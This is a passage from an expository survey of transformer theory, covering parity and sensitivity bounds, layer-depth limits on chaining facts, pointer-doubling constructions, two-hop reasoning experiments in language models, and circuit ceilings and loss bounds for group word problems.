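The network reads its answer from the vector at the last position, so flipping one earlier bit in a string of length n changes the output by an amount of order 1/n. But the flip always changes the parity, so the network must give almost the same probabilities to two strings with opposite correct answers. As strings get longer, its loss approaches 1 bit, the same as guessing with even odds.

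This is a limit on confidence. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 every time has perfect accuracy but a high loss. The limit also applies only to long strings. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer reaches perfect accuracy or the best possible loss, but its number of heads (the attention computations that a layer runs side by side), its number of layers or the size of its parameters must grow with that length.

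### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly on strings of every length. Its input has a marker at position 0, before the bits. The input at each position i includes the fraction i/n and whether i is even or odd, where n counts the marker as well as the bits.

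Take n = 10 and the bits 101100000, which contain k = 3 ones. In the first layer every position attends equally to all ten tokens. The average of the bits is k/n = 0.3, and the share of the marker is 1/n = 0.1. The feed-forward step at position i then combines these with i/n to compute

( max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ) / n

This equals 1/n when i = k and zero for every other whole number i, so only position 3 gets a flag. The second layer has two heads that average the flags over the string, one giving more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The network subtracts the second average from the first. The result, s, is positive because 3 is odd. With four ones, the flag would be at position 4 and s would be negative.

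For even n, the size of s is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly each head favours its positions. This shrinks faster than Hahn's bound requires. The table gives the values for c = 1.

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average when one bit flips | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Size of s | 0.015 | 0.0000015 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.504 | 0.5000004 |
| Loss in bits | 0.989 | 0.999999 |
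| Size of s after layer normalisation, ε = 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |
| Size of s after layer normalisation, ε = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Chiang and Cholak's network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and its loss rose with string length towards 1 bit, as the theory predicts.

The last two rows show a way around Hahn's bound. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Applied to the pair (s, −s) with ε = 0, it returns (1, −1) or (−1, 1) however small s is. This removes the fixed limit, assumed in step 3, on how much a layer can magnify a difference. Chiang and Cholak proved that with ε = 0 the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero at every length. But all the implementations they knew of use a positive ε, which restores the limit. For one particular length, larger output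 weights would also work (a factor of ten million is plenty for n = 1,000), but the factor has to keep growing with n.

Chiang and Cholak conclude that computing a function, computing it with low loss and learning it are three different things. They consider loss a poor measure of what a transformer can express, because it can depend on a detail as minor as the value of ε.

### The smallest transformers for parity

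Two layers are also the minimum. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no transformer with one layer computes parity on strings of every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, the largest possible value. For the majority of three bits it is 1.5, because 000 and 111 have no such bit and the other six strings have two each. For the majority of about a thousand bits it is only around 25, because in most strings the majority is too large for one flip to reverse.

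In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The rest of the network has a fixed size, so its answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A known theorem limits how often such a sign changes when one bit flips, so the transformer's average sensitivity is at most √n times some power of log n, which is enough for majority but too little for parity.

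The result holds only if the read-out after attention stays the same size as the string's length n grows. Hsu (2026) notes in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that a single head is enough if the read-out may become more complex with n. He proved that the number of heads times the degree of the read-out must grow in proportion to n. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives his bound as n/4, so a one-layer network with a linear read-out needs at least 250 heads to compute the parity of 1,000 bits.

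Theorists have been using more layers to remove the unrealistic features of the early constructions. Chiang and Cholak's positional encoding i/n uses the length of the whole string at every position, which isn't available to a model that reads from left to right. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) avoids this requirement with three layers, but each position still has to attend to all the others. A 2025 construction by Yang and colleagues works from left to right with two layers but needs hard attention and ε = 0.

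The 2026 construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues computes parity with four layers, using softmax attention and no layer normalisation. It works with or without left-to-right masking, and its positional encodings depend only on the position. The early layers turn the count of ones into attention scores that peak at the position whose number equals the count. Almost all the attention goes to that position, which contributes +1 if its number is even and −1 if it is odd. The output stays close to +1 or −1 on long strings, so confidence does not decay with length.

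Hahn's bound doesn't apply because the encodings, and with them the attention scores, grow without limit. The growth is only polynomial in n, but one entry of each encoding is the tenth power of the position. At position 1,000 that entry is 10^30, while the largest number the common 16-bit format can hold is about 65,000.

### Steep and narrow solutions

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their own solution. It did not learn parity, and many other settings did no better. To see why, they varied the one weight in their solution that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1. As the weight moves away from 1, the loss swings up and down so fast that gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the loss, would have little chance of returning the weight to 1.

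The construction shows where the swings come from. If the weight is 1.002 instead of 1 and the string has 500 ones, the network computes a count of 501, flags the wrong position and gives the opposite answer. With five ones, the weight would have to reach 1.2 to cause the same error. The weight must therefore be more precise as strings get longer.

Hahn and Rofin showed that a large class of transformers has this problem. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output, over all strings, when someone nudges the parameters by a tiny random amount. If the outputs are +1 and −1, their theorem puts the sharpness on long inputs at no less than

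(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. However small the nudge, the bound holds once the strings are long enough. For parity it is 1, the same squared error as a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority it falls to zero as n grows, and the theorem predicts no trouble.

The proof starts from the fact that a transformer sensitive to every bit needs either large parameters or a layer normalisation that strongly magnifies small differences. For parity, this requirement grows with n. Layer normalisation magnifies strongly only when its input vector has a variance close to zero. A random nudge to the parameters almost always increases that variance, which sharply reduces the magnification. The network then becomes far less sensitive and can no longer agree with parity on most strings. Transformers that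 compute parity are therefore isolated points in parameter space, surrounded by much less sensitive networks.

The theorem holds for any ε ≥ 0 but requires the width to be more than 12 times the number of layers, as it usually is in practice. It also assumes bounded positional encodings, so it does not cover the four-layer construction of 2026.

In their main experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers (two layers, two heads, width 128) on four functions. They used a separate network for each input length from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per function and length, and measured the sharpness of the solutions.

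| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.05 |
| Majority | grows as √n | 0.0018 |
| First bit of the string | 1 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | no significant change |

The slope for parity is about 28 times that for majority, and by 30 bits the sharpness of the parity networks was close to the limit of 1. In training runs on 25-bit strings, the loss stayed high and then dropped suddenly, just as the sharpness jumped. When the network could output the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

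These networks did learn parity, each at its own fixed length. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed to converge because they wanted to compare solutions, so the slopes describe the solutions, not how often training finds them. At the much greater lengths where they also tested the other functions, they could not train a comparable network for parity. Their theorem also explains why success at one length does not generalize to longer strings. Training never reaches the exact minimum, and even a slight deviation eventually makes the answers wrong as the strings grow.

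Hahn and Rofin also tested whether the bias toward flat solutions affects how networks generalize from incomplete data. They drew random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used the trained networks to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with less training data. New networks trained on the completed functions also reached flatter minima than networks trained on the true ones.

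### What the steepness leaves open

Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the shape of the loss surface around a solution, and they note it does not describe the path training takes. The theorem covers transformers in which every position sees the whole string, and they leave open whether left-to-right models face the same limits.

Average sensitivity may also be too coarse a measure. The function that returns the first bit of a string has an average sensitivity of 1, so it counts as easy under Hahn and Rofin's theory. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) instead considers how many strings have a sensitivity of zero, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. A randomly initialised transformer has many such strings once the input is long enough. Parity and the first-bit function have none, because flipping the first bit always changes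 the answer. A randomly initialised transformer therefore has probability zero of computing either function on long inputs.

Chiang and Cholak's experiments give this some support. Their transformers learned the first-bit function on short strings, but those trained with n = 10 did hardly better than guessing at n = 1,000. Multiplying all attention scores by log n fixed this, because it stops the weight on the first bit from fading as the string grows. No such fix exists for parity, because the network needs every bit and so can't concentrate on one.

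Steep minima may not be the only obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, a different kind of model that combines its inputs in pairs through small tables of numbers. The paper proves that, for parity, no false minimum with the smallest possible weights blocks the way to the solution. Training may still make very slow progress once the network has half learned the function.

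### Within the class but out of training's reach

On random bit strings, the Bayes loss on parity and the loss of the best TC0 circuit are both zero, so there is no circuit gap. There need not be an architecture gap in accuracy either, since transformers with two or four layers can be right on every string. The architecture gap in loss approaches 1 bit on long strings if the parameters and encodings are bounded and ε is positive, but it can be close to zero with ε = 0 or growing encodings. So when a trained transformer performs at chance on 50-bit strings, its poor accuracy is a training gap, because some other setting of its parameters would do better.

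An optimality explanation whose only constraint is membership in TC0 would wrongly predict that transformers succeed at parity. Replacing TC0 with AC0 gives the right prediction for the wrong reason, because AC0 also excludes majority, which transformers learn reliably. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes this point about several theories that correctly predict failure on parity. The transformers trained in the paper could not fit even the training data, which suggests that the optimiser got stuck rather than that the architecture cannot express a solution.

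One response is to count training among the resources and ask for the best function that gradient descent can reach. If done after the fact, this would excuse any failure, since anything a network did not learn could be declared unreachable. Average sensitivity avoids that problem because it can be computed from the task before training starts. It separates parity from majority, which membership in TC0 does not, and its prediction for the first-bit function could turn out to be wrong. But Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns the limit of very long strings, so it does not give the length at which a particular network should begin to fail, or the accuracy it should reach before then.

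## How many facts can a transformer chain together in one pass?

Unlike parity, which depends on every bit of the input, the question "Where was John's mother born?" depends on only two facts. But a reader has to find out who John's mother is before knowing whose birthplace to look for.

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people, then the birthplaces of those mothers, and ends with this question. The first list is a function g from people to mothers, and the second is a function f from mothers to places. The answer is the composition f(g(x)), where x is John. The k-step version, often called a k-hop question, applies k functions in a row:

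f_k( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

A shallow circuit can answer the two-step question. A few gates per list entry check whether the name is John, OR gates collect the mother's name from the matching entry, and a second copy of this circuit finds her birthplace. There is thus no circuit gap, and any errors a transformer cannot avoid come from the way it moves information between positions. A gap can appear when k, the number of chained facts, grows with the length of the prompt. For example, tracking the five cups through n moves means chaining n facts of the form "position 3 before move 7 leads to position 1 after it", and no TC0 circuit family can follow all such chains unless TC0 equals NC1.

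### How much one layer can pass on

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a round of messages between tokens, with the length of the vectors limiting the size of each message. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Its proofs assume that each person can do unlimited computation, so a limit proved this way holds whatever the feed-forward steps compute.

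*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses this method to show that a single layer cannot compose functions over a large enough domain. The proof divides the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of birthplaces, and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

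Grace only needs to send the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye doesn't know that name, so she can't tell which birthplace matters. With n mothers and n possible birthplaces, there are n^n possible lists, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which list she has. For four mothers and four towns, there are 256 lists, so she needs 8 bits. If she sends only 7 bits, she has 128 messages for 256 lists, so at least two lists share a message. Those two lists differ on at least one mother's birthplace, and if she is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which birthplace is correct.

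In a transformer layer, Faye's message has a fixed size. At the position of the question, each attention head computes an average over all tokens, which is one sum divided by another. Both sums split into three parts:

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the weighted sum of the value vectors at Faye's tokens, and F′ is the sum of their weights. The other letters stand for the same quantities at Grace's and Xavier's tokens. If a head's output has d numbers, then F has d numbers and F′ is one more. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye's tokens contribute H(d + 1)p bits. One layer therefore cannot answer every composition question if

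H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The theorem also shows that when the lists are random, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the difference between the two sides.

Unlike the TC0 bound, this inequality applies at a finite size, so anyone can check it for a particular model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained Llama-type transformers with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Assuming the usual split into 32 heads of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, Faye's tokens contribute 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits per layer. The bound takes effect at about 5,300 mothers.

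| Mothers in the list (n) | Bits needed (n log₂ n) | Minimum error rate for one such layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | none |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | none |
| 6,000 | 75,304 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 32% |

Because a shallow circuit makes no errors here, the 17% in the fourth row is entirely an architecture gap. However, a prompt about 5,300 mothers would contain 10,600 sentences, and Allen-Zhu trained these transformers on sequences of only 4,096 tokens. The transformers also have 32 layers rather than one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They suspect that real layers fail on much smaller problems, because the proof allows the best possible encoding of a list, while attention can only send weighted sums.

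The mothers matter less to the proof than the example suggests, since the proof puts no limit on Grace's message. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. Before the first layer, the vector at that token doesn't contain Einstein's name, so the attention weights cannot depend on it. The theorem is about looking something up when the search term is at another position. A second layer removes the problem, because once the first has brought "Helen" to the position of the question, the second can attend to her birthplace.

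### The price of one missing layer

Peng and colleagues had only conditional results for transformers with several layers. One concerns the task of deciding whether some chain of the permitted steps listed in a prompt leads from a starting point to a goal. If a standard conjecture about computers with very little memory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for all long prompts.

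Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that needs no conjecture. It applies to decoders, the left-to-right models that generate text. For every number of layers L, they constructed a task with L compositions that no L-layer decoder can solve if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With one more layer the task becomes easy. The decoder then needs only a constant number of heads, and the length of its vectors can grow as slowly as a power of log n.

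The task resembles planning a trip with L bus rides. For each ride, the prompt has a timetable that gives the next town for every town and day of the week. The timetables come in reverse order, with the last ride first, and the days of travel come at the very end. In a decoder, each position draws only on earlier ones, so the vectors at the timetables cannot contain the days. The last position has to work out the trip one ride after another. (In the actual construction, timetables nearer the front are also much longer, so the later positions are too few to copy them.)

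This argument doesn't apply to encoders, in which every position sees the whole prompt, because the timetable positions can use the days. Encoders solve the task with a number of layers proportional to log L. Chen and colleagues explain that a comparable lower bound for encoders would settle a major open question about threshold circuits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta also say that it would be a breakthrough.

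The exponent shrinks so fast that the theorem's guarantee does not apply to real prompts. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. Hdp is 65,536, or 2^16, for the model above, so a two-layer version is guaranteed to fail only when the prompt has at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem does show that depth can matter far more than width, since no modest increase in vector size makes up for the missing layer on long enough prompts.

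### Doubling the length of a hop

Chains are much easier to follow when each link can be found without the question. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied hops within a string of letters. To make one hop, find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and move to the letter right after it. Take the string

b a e b c a b e b d e a

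and start at the final a. The previous a comes just before a b, so the first hop lands on that b. The nearest b to the left of it comes just before a c, so the second hop lands on c.

Making the hops one by one would take about k layers. But all positions can find their own first hop at the same time, whether or not the chain will pass through them. In the next layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the place it points to, which gives it a pointer two hops long. The layer after that gives four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that a left-to-right transformer with one head per layer and vectors of constant length can make k hops with

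⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two hops take 3 layers and sixteen take 6. With 32 layers, a transformer could make about two billion hops, more than any prompt has room for. This doesn't contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, because doubling fails on the bus trip. A timetable position cannot find its next stop without knowing the day.

Sanford and colleagues also give a lower bound on depth, which depends on a conjecture. The conjecture is that many computers, each holding a small part of a graph, need about log N rounds of messages to tell a ring of N nodes from two rings of half that size. If the conjecture is true, k hops require a depth proportional to log k, at least when k grows as a suitable power of the prompt's length and the transformer is narrow compared with k.

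To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained transformers with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. The inputs were strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, and the task required up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The networks' attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction.

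Theory and training agree much better here than they do for parity. A depth limit alone roughly accounts for which tasks these networks learn. But the exact threshold comes from the construction, which shows that a certain number of layers is enough. The lower bound is conditional and only gives the rate at which the required depth grows, so it doesn't rule out a five-layer network that makes 16 hops.

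### What recurrent networks trade for depth

In Sanford and colleagues' task, a recurrent network must select what to keep in its fixed-size memory before it has read enough to determine which letters the chain will visit. They proved that a recurrent network with fewer than k layers needs a memory that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the string. The result also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which work like recurrent networks when generating text. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts Peng and colleagues' one-layer argument to state-space models.

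Transformers do not always have the advantage. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, compared the architectures on questions with a tree structure, such as

(6 + 2) · (4 − 5)

In (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), the two brackets can be worked out at the same time, but both must be finished before the multiplication. These steps form a tree. A transformer with L − 1 layers can handle all trees up to depth L if the position encodings describe the tree. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for trees of every size.

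A recurrent network with five layers can solve trees of any size if its memory grows as log n and the symbols come in a suitable order. In this order, each operation follows its inputs, as in 6 2 + 4 5 − · for the example, and the branch that needs more storage comes first. The network stores partial results on a stack and removes them when an operation uses them. Starting with the branch that needs more storage keeps the stack short, so a balanced tree with 1,024 numbers at the bottom needs room for only about ten partial results.

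In a bad order, the memory has to grow in proportion to n. Suppose the question is whether a₁ and b₁ are both true, or a₂ and b₂, and so on, and all the a's come before all the b's. The network has to store every a, because the answer might depend on any of them.

On such questions, an optimality explanation would therefore predict that a transformer does worse as the tree gets deeper, and that a recurrent network does worse when the same symbols appear in a different order. The word problem for rearrangements of five objects favours recurrent networks more clearly, because one of constant size can solve it, as Yehudai and colleagues note.

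### Two-hop questions in trained language models

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises early experiments that asked models about facts from their training data. In 2023, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", in which models answered both single questions correctly but failed the combined one. A year later, Biran and colleagues found that the intermediate answer was often present inside the model, but that higher layers often did not use it.

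A model can also answer correctly without chaining facts together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" simply because the training data often mentions her together with that country. Their test leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

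Invented facts avoid the problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one they already knew. Both kinds of question have two hops, so a limit on the number of hops cannot explain the difference.

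Newer models do better with real facts. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

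If every hop had the same independent chance of success, 60% accuracy on two-hop questions would imply about 77% per hop and 46% on three-hop questions. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives 17% on three-hop questions. Both models scored below these predictions, so the third hop seems to lower accuracy by more than one additional chance of error would. The comparison is rough because the two-hop and three-hop questions involve different facts, some of which may be harder to recall.

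Allen-Zhu put all the facts in the prompt. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens. Some were transformers and the others were linear models, a family related to recurrent networks. In the two-hop test, three statements gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of those people. The model had to answer a question that required both kinds of statement. Guessing would score 33.3%.

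No model reliably did better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The linear models had trouble even with one hop. When they had to retrieve a single birth year from 500 tokens, they all did worse than transformers of the same size. The memory bounds would suggest a difference in this direction, though a model of this size should be able to store 500 tokens.

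### Failures that the bounds do not predict

The bounds don't explain the transformers' two-hop results. With three birth years, n log₂ n is less than 5 bits, while a single layer of the largest model can pass on 66,048 bits. The construction of Sanford and colleagues needs 3 layers for two hops, and the largest model has 32. Some other setting of its parameters would almost certainly answer correctly, so its failure is a training gap. Sanford and colleagues' networks learned up to 16 hops with at most 5 million parameters, although they trained only on this task and used letters instead of sentences.

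Allen-Zhu similarly recommends adding examples of reasoning over the prompt early in pretraining, well before the first trillion tokens. He tested the models before any fine-tuning, so the scores do not show how well they would do afterwards, though he argues that such a skill can be hard to add late.

Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover questions about facts from the training data, because its proof requires a list of birthplaces that can change from prompt to prompt. If the list never changes, the feed-forward step can contain it, and Faye has nothing to send. In principle, the weights could even store the birthplace of John's mother as a single fact.

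But storing every combination would soon take too much room. With a million people and 100 kinds of fact that each lead from one person to another, there are 100 million single facts, 10 billion two-hop facts and a trillion three-hop facts. A model that answers many such questions must therefore chain at least some facts during the pass.

Where a fact is stored could matter here. Suppose only layer 10 stores the fact that Helen was born in Leeds, but the model doesn't identify Helen as the answer to the first hop until layer 15. Layer 10 has already run by then, so it can't use her name to look up her birthplace. Doubling doesn't help, because it relies on facts laid out at different positions in the prompt. A second copy of the fact in a later layer would solve the problem, but the model would have to learn that copy during training.

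This could explain why higher layers often fail to use an intermediate answer that is already present. It might also explain the results with made-up facts, if facts that appear in many contexts during training are stored in more layers. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the limit to what the pretraining data contains. But the explanation assumes that models process the hops in layer order, which researchers are still testing. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines this assumption on questions with two, three and four hops, including those that models get wrong even though they have learned each individual fact.

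## What is the best prediction that fits in one pass?

Circuit classes group problems by what it takes to solve them exactly, so a task's class is not enough to work out how well a transformer could do on average. An optimality explanation needs the lowest expected loss that the network's limits allow, and preferably the predictions that achieve it.

Researchers have derived such constrained optima in two ways. The first is to start from a circuit class and bound the accuracy of every transformer with a fixed number of layers. The second is to work out what an ideal predictor becomes when it must take the form of attention.

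### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling for circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that have depth at most d and at most n^s gates. The number s is the size exponent. The circuits may also read random bits r, since a language model uses randomness when it samples a token. If inputs x of length n come from a fixed distribution and y(x) is the right answer, then

ceiling(n, d, s) = highest Pr[ C(x, r) = y(x) ] over all such circuits C

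The definition only makes sense if d and s stay fixed while n grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store every answer in a lookup table. A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five cups, has 60^10 sequences of ten moves, or about 6 × 10^17. At n = 10, a table of all of them fits within n^18 gates, so the ceiling for s = 18 is 1. For 100 moves the table would need about 10^178 rows, while n^18 is only 10^36. A bound on the ceiling therefore holds for every d and s once n passes a threshold that depends on d and s.

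He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit family is right on every input.
- It is *average-case serial* if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount ε on all long inputs.
- It is *maximally serial* if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing, plus at most a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

The word problem of A5 can be inherently serial without being average-case serial. Suppose nearly all sequences contain at most three real moves, and every other step is "do nothing". A circuit can mark the real moves, count to find their order, and look up their combined effect. It is right on all but a vanishing share of inputs, so the ceiling approaches 1, even though the rare sequences with many real moves remain out of reach if TC0 differs from NC1. A benchmark drawn from this distribution would show no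 sign of a depth limit.

When all moves are equally likely, the best possible accuracy depends on the group. Half of the 120 rearrangements in S5 are even, meaning they can be made with an even number of swaps of two cups, and the rest are odd. A shallow circuit can tell whether the result is even or odd by counting the odd moves in the sequence. That leaves 60 candidates, and guessing among them gives an accuracy of 1/60, twice the rate of blind guessing. More generally, any feature of the answer that a shallow circuit can compute raises the best possible accuracy to at least 1/m, where m is the number of answers still possible. A5 contains only the even rearrangements, so counting odd moves gives no information, and the best possible accuracy is the blind guessing rate of 1/60.

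### Why a slight edge would be enough

Proofs of a ceiling this low are unusual. The proof for A5 uses random self-reduction, which disguises any particular sequence as a random one.

Suppose a shallow circuit names the product of a random sequence correctly 2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The following procedure would use it to find the product of any given sequence, here g₁, g₂, g₃:

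1. *Disguise the moves.* Draw four random rearrangements h₀ to h₃ and replace the three moves with h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂ and h₂⁻¹g₃h₃, where h⁻¹ reverses h. Each disguised move ends in a fresh random rearrangement, so the new sequence is uniformly random whatever the old one was.
2. *Undo the disguise.* In the product of the new sequence, h₁ and h₂ cancel against their reverses, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Putting h₀ before the circuit's answer and h₃⁻¹ after it gives a guess at the original product.
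3. *Repeat.* Make a large but polynomial number of such guesses in parallel and count how often each of the 60 answers comes up.
4. *Match the pattern.* Choose the answer that best explains these counts.
5. *Fix the random bits.* With enough guesses, the chance of error on any one input is smaller than one divided by the number of inputs. Some single setting of the random bits must therefore work for all of them, and a circuit can have that setting built in.

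The fourth step has to use the pattern of errors, because a simple vote could pick a wrong answer. For example, if the circuit is right 2% of the time and makes each of 15 particular errors (swapping two pairs of cups) 4% of the time, the most common guesses are all wrong. The disguise ensures that the errors follow the same pattern for every input, so the circuit can store this pattern in advance and find the answer for which the guesses match it.

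Only one answer can fit. If two did, the pattern would look the same from two different centres. The random h₀ would spread this symmetry to related rearrangements and eventually to all 60, because A5 cannot be simplified to a smaller group that keeps part of the information. Every answer would then be equally common, so the right one would appear 1/60 of the time (about 1.7%), which contradicts the assumed 2%. In S5 the symmetry can stop at the 60 even rearrangements, so an accuracy of 1/60 is consistent with the argument there, and counting odd moves achieves it.

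All these steps take constant depth. A circuit with a slight edge on random sequences would therefore yield a threshold circuit that multiplies every sequence in A5 correctly. By Barrington's theorem, such circuits can compute everything in NC1. The argument works for an edge as small as any fixed power of 1/n. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved a closely related result in 2013, on which He and colleagues base their ceiling.

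The usual conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ implies only that every shallow family fails at infinitely many lengths. Some family might still succeed at infinitely many others, such as the powers of two, and the ceiling at those lengths would be 1. To rule this out, He and colleagues assume that every family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Under the usual conjecture alone, their bound still holds at infinitely many lengths. Both versions concern non-uniform circuits, because the construction stores the error pattern for each length.

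### A ceiling that needs no conjecture

For parity at constant precision, where one pass lies in AC0, the corresponding ceiling is a theorem. On random strings of n bits, a circuit of depth d with S gates is right with probability at most

1/2 + 2^(−κn / (log S)^(d−1))

for some constant κ. He and colleagues take this bound from work by Johan Håstad. It makes parity maximally serial for AC0, and no later discovery about TC0 and NC1 can change that. With precision that grows as log n, the ceiling for parity is 1.

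The proof is unconditional, but the bound is useful only for very long strings or very shallow circuits. For a million bits, a circuit with n² = 10^12 gates, and κ = 1 for illustration, the exponent at depth 3 is about −630, so accuracy cannot measurably exceed one half. At depth 5 the exponent is about −0.4, and the formula gives a limit above 1, which excludes nothing. A transformer with dozens of layers becomes a circuit with hundreds of levels, so the bound excludes nothing there either at this length. The A5 ceiling has no such explicit formula, so it cannot be evaluated at a given length.

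### From accuracy to loss

Language models are trained to minimize loss, but He and colleagues state their ceilings as accuracies. The derivation of a loss below uses their result but is not in their paper.

An exact Bayesian predictor for A5 starts the running product at the identity ("do nothing") and updates it after every move. At the end, it assigns probability 1 to the right answer, so its loss is zero at every length.

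Now let q(y | x) be the probability that a transformer gives to the right answer y after one pass. If it samples its answer from q, its accuracy is the average of q(y | x) over all inputs. He and colleagues show that sampling is itself shallow, since a circuit can add up the probabilities and compare them with a random number. The average therefore cannot exceed the ceiling:

E[ q(y | x) ] ≤ 1/60 + a negligible term

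The loss is the average of −log q, which is not the same as −log of the average. If q is 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, which corresponds to 1 bit, but the average loss is 1.74 bits. The logarithm punishes low probabilities more than it rewards high ones. Jensen's inequality states this in general:

E[ −log q(y | x) ] ≥ −log E[ q(y | x) ] ≥ log 60, up to a negligible term

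The loss is at least about ln 60 ≈ 4.09 nats, or 5.91 bits. A predictor that gives each of the 60 answers the same probability has exactly this loss. So no one-pass transformer does noticeably better than a uniform guess on long inputs, and the whole 5.91 bits is a circuit gap.

The same reasoning gives a lowest loss for other groups. Z60 describes the moves of a minute hand with 60 positions. A4 × Z5 combines the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with a five-position dial, and its word problem is in TC0 even though the order of its moves matters.

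| Word problem | Answers | Guessing | Ceiling, long inputs | Lowest one-pass loss, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 0 bits |
| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 5.91 bits |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 5.91 bits |

For S5, blind guessing costs 6.91 bits. The optimum is one bit lower because a shallow circuit can tell even results from odd ones.

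For A5, the lowest possible loss for a sufficiently wide 80-layer transformer is zero up to about 220,000 moves, the most that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can handle. If the conjecture is true, the lowest possible loss rises to 5.91 bits as the sequences grow. No one has proved where the rise begins for a particular transformer, or how steep it is.

### Bayesian updating in the form of attention

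Starting from the architecture gives a more detailed description of the best prediction, though for much simpler tasks. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token well, an observer has to use the tokens so far to infer which state the model is probably in.

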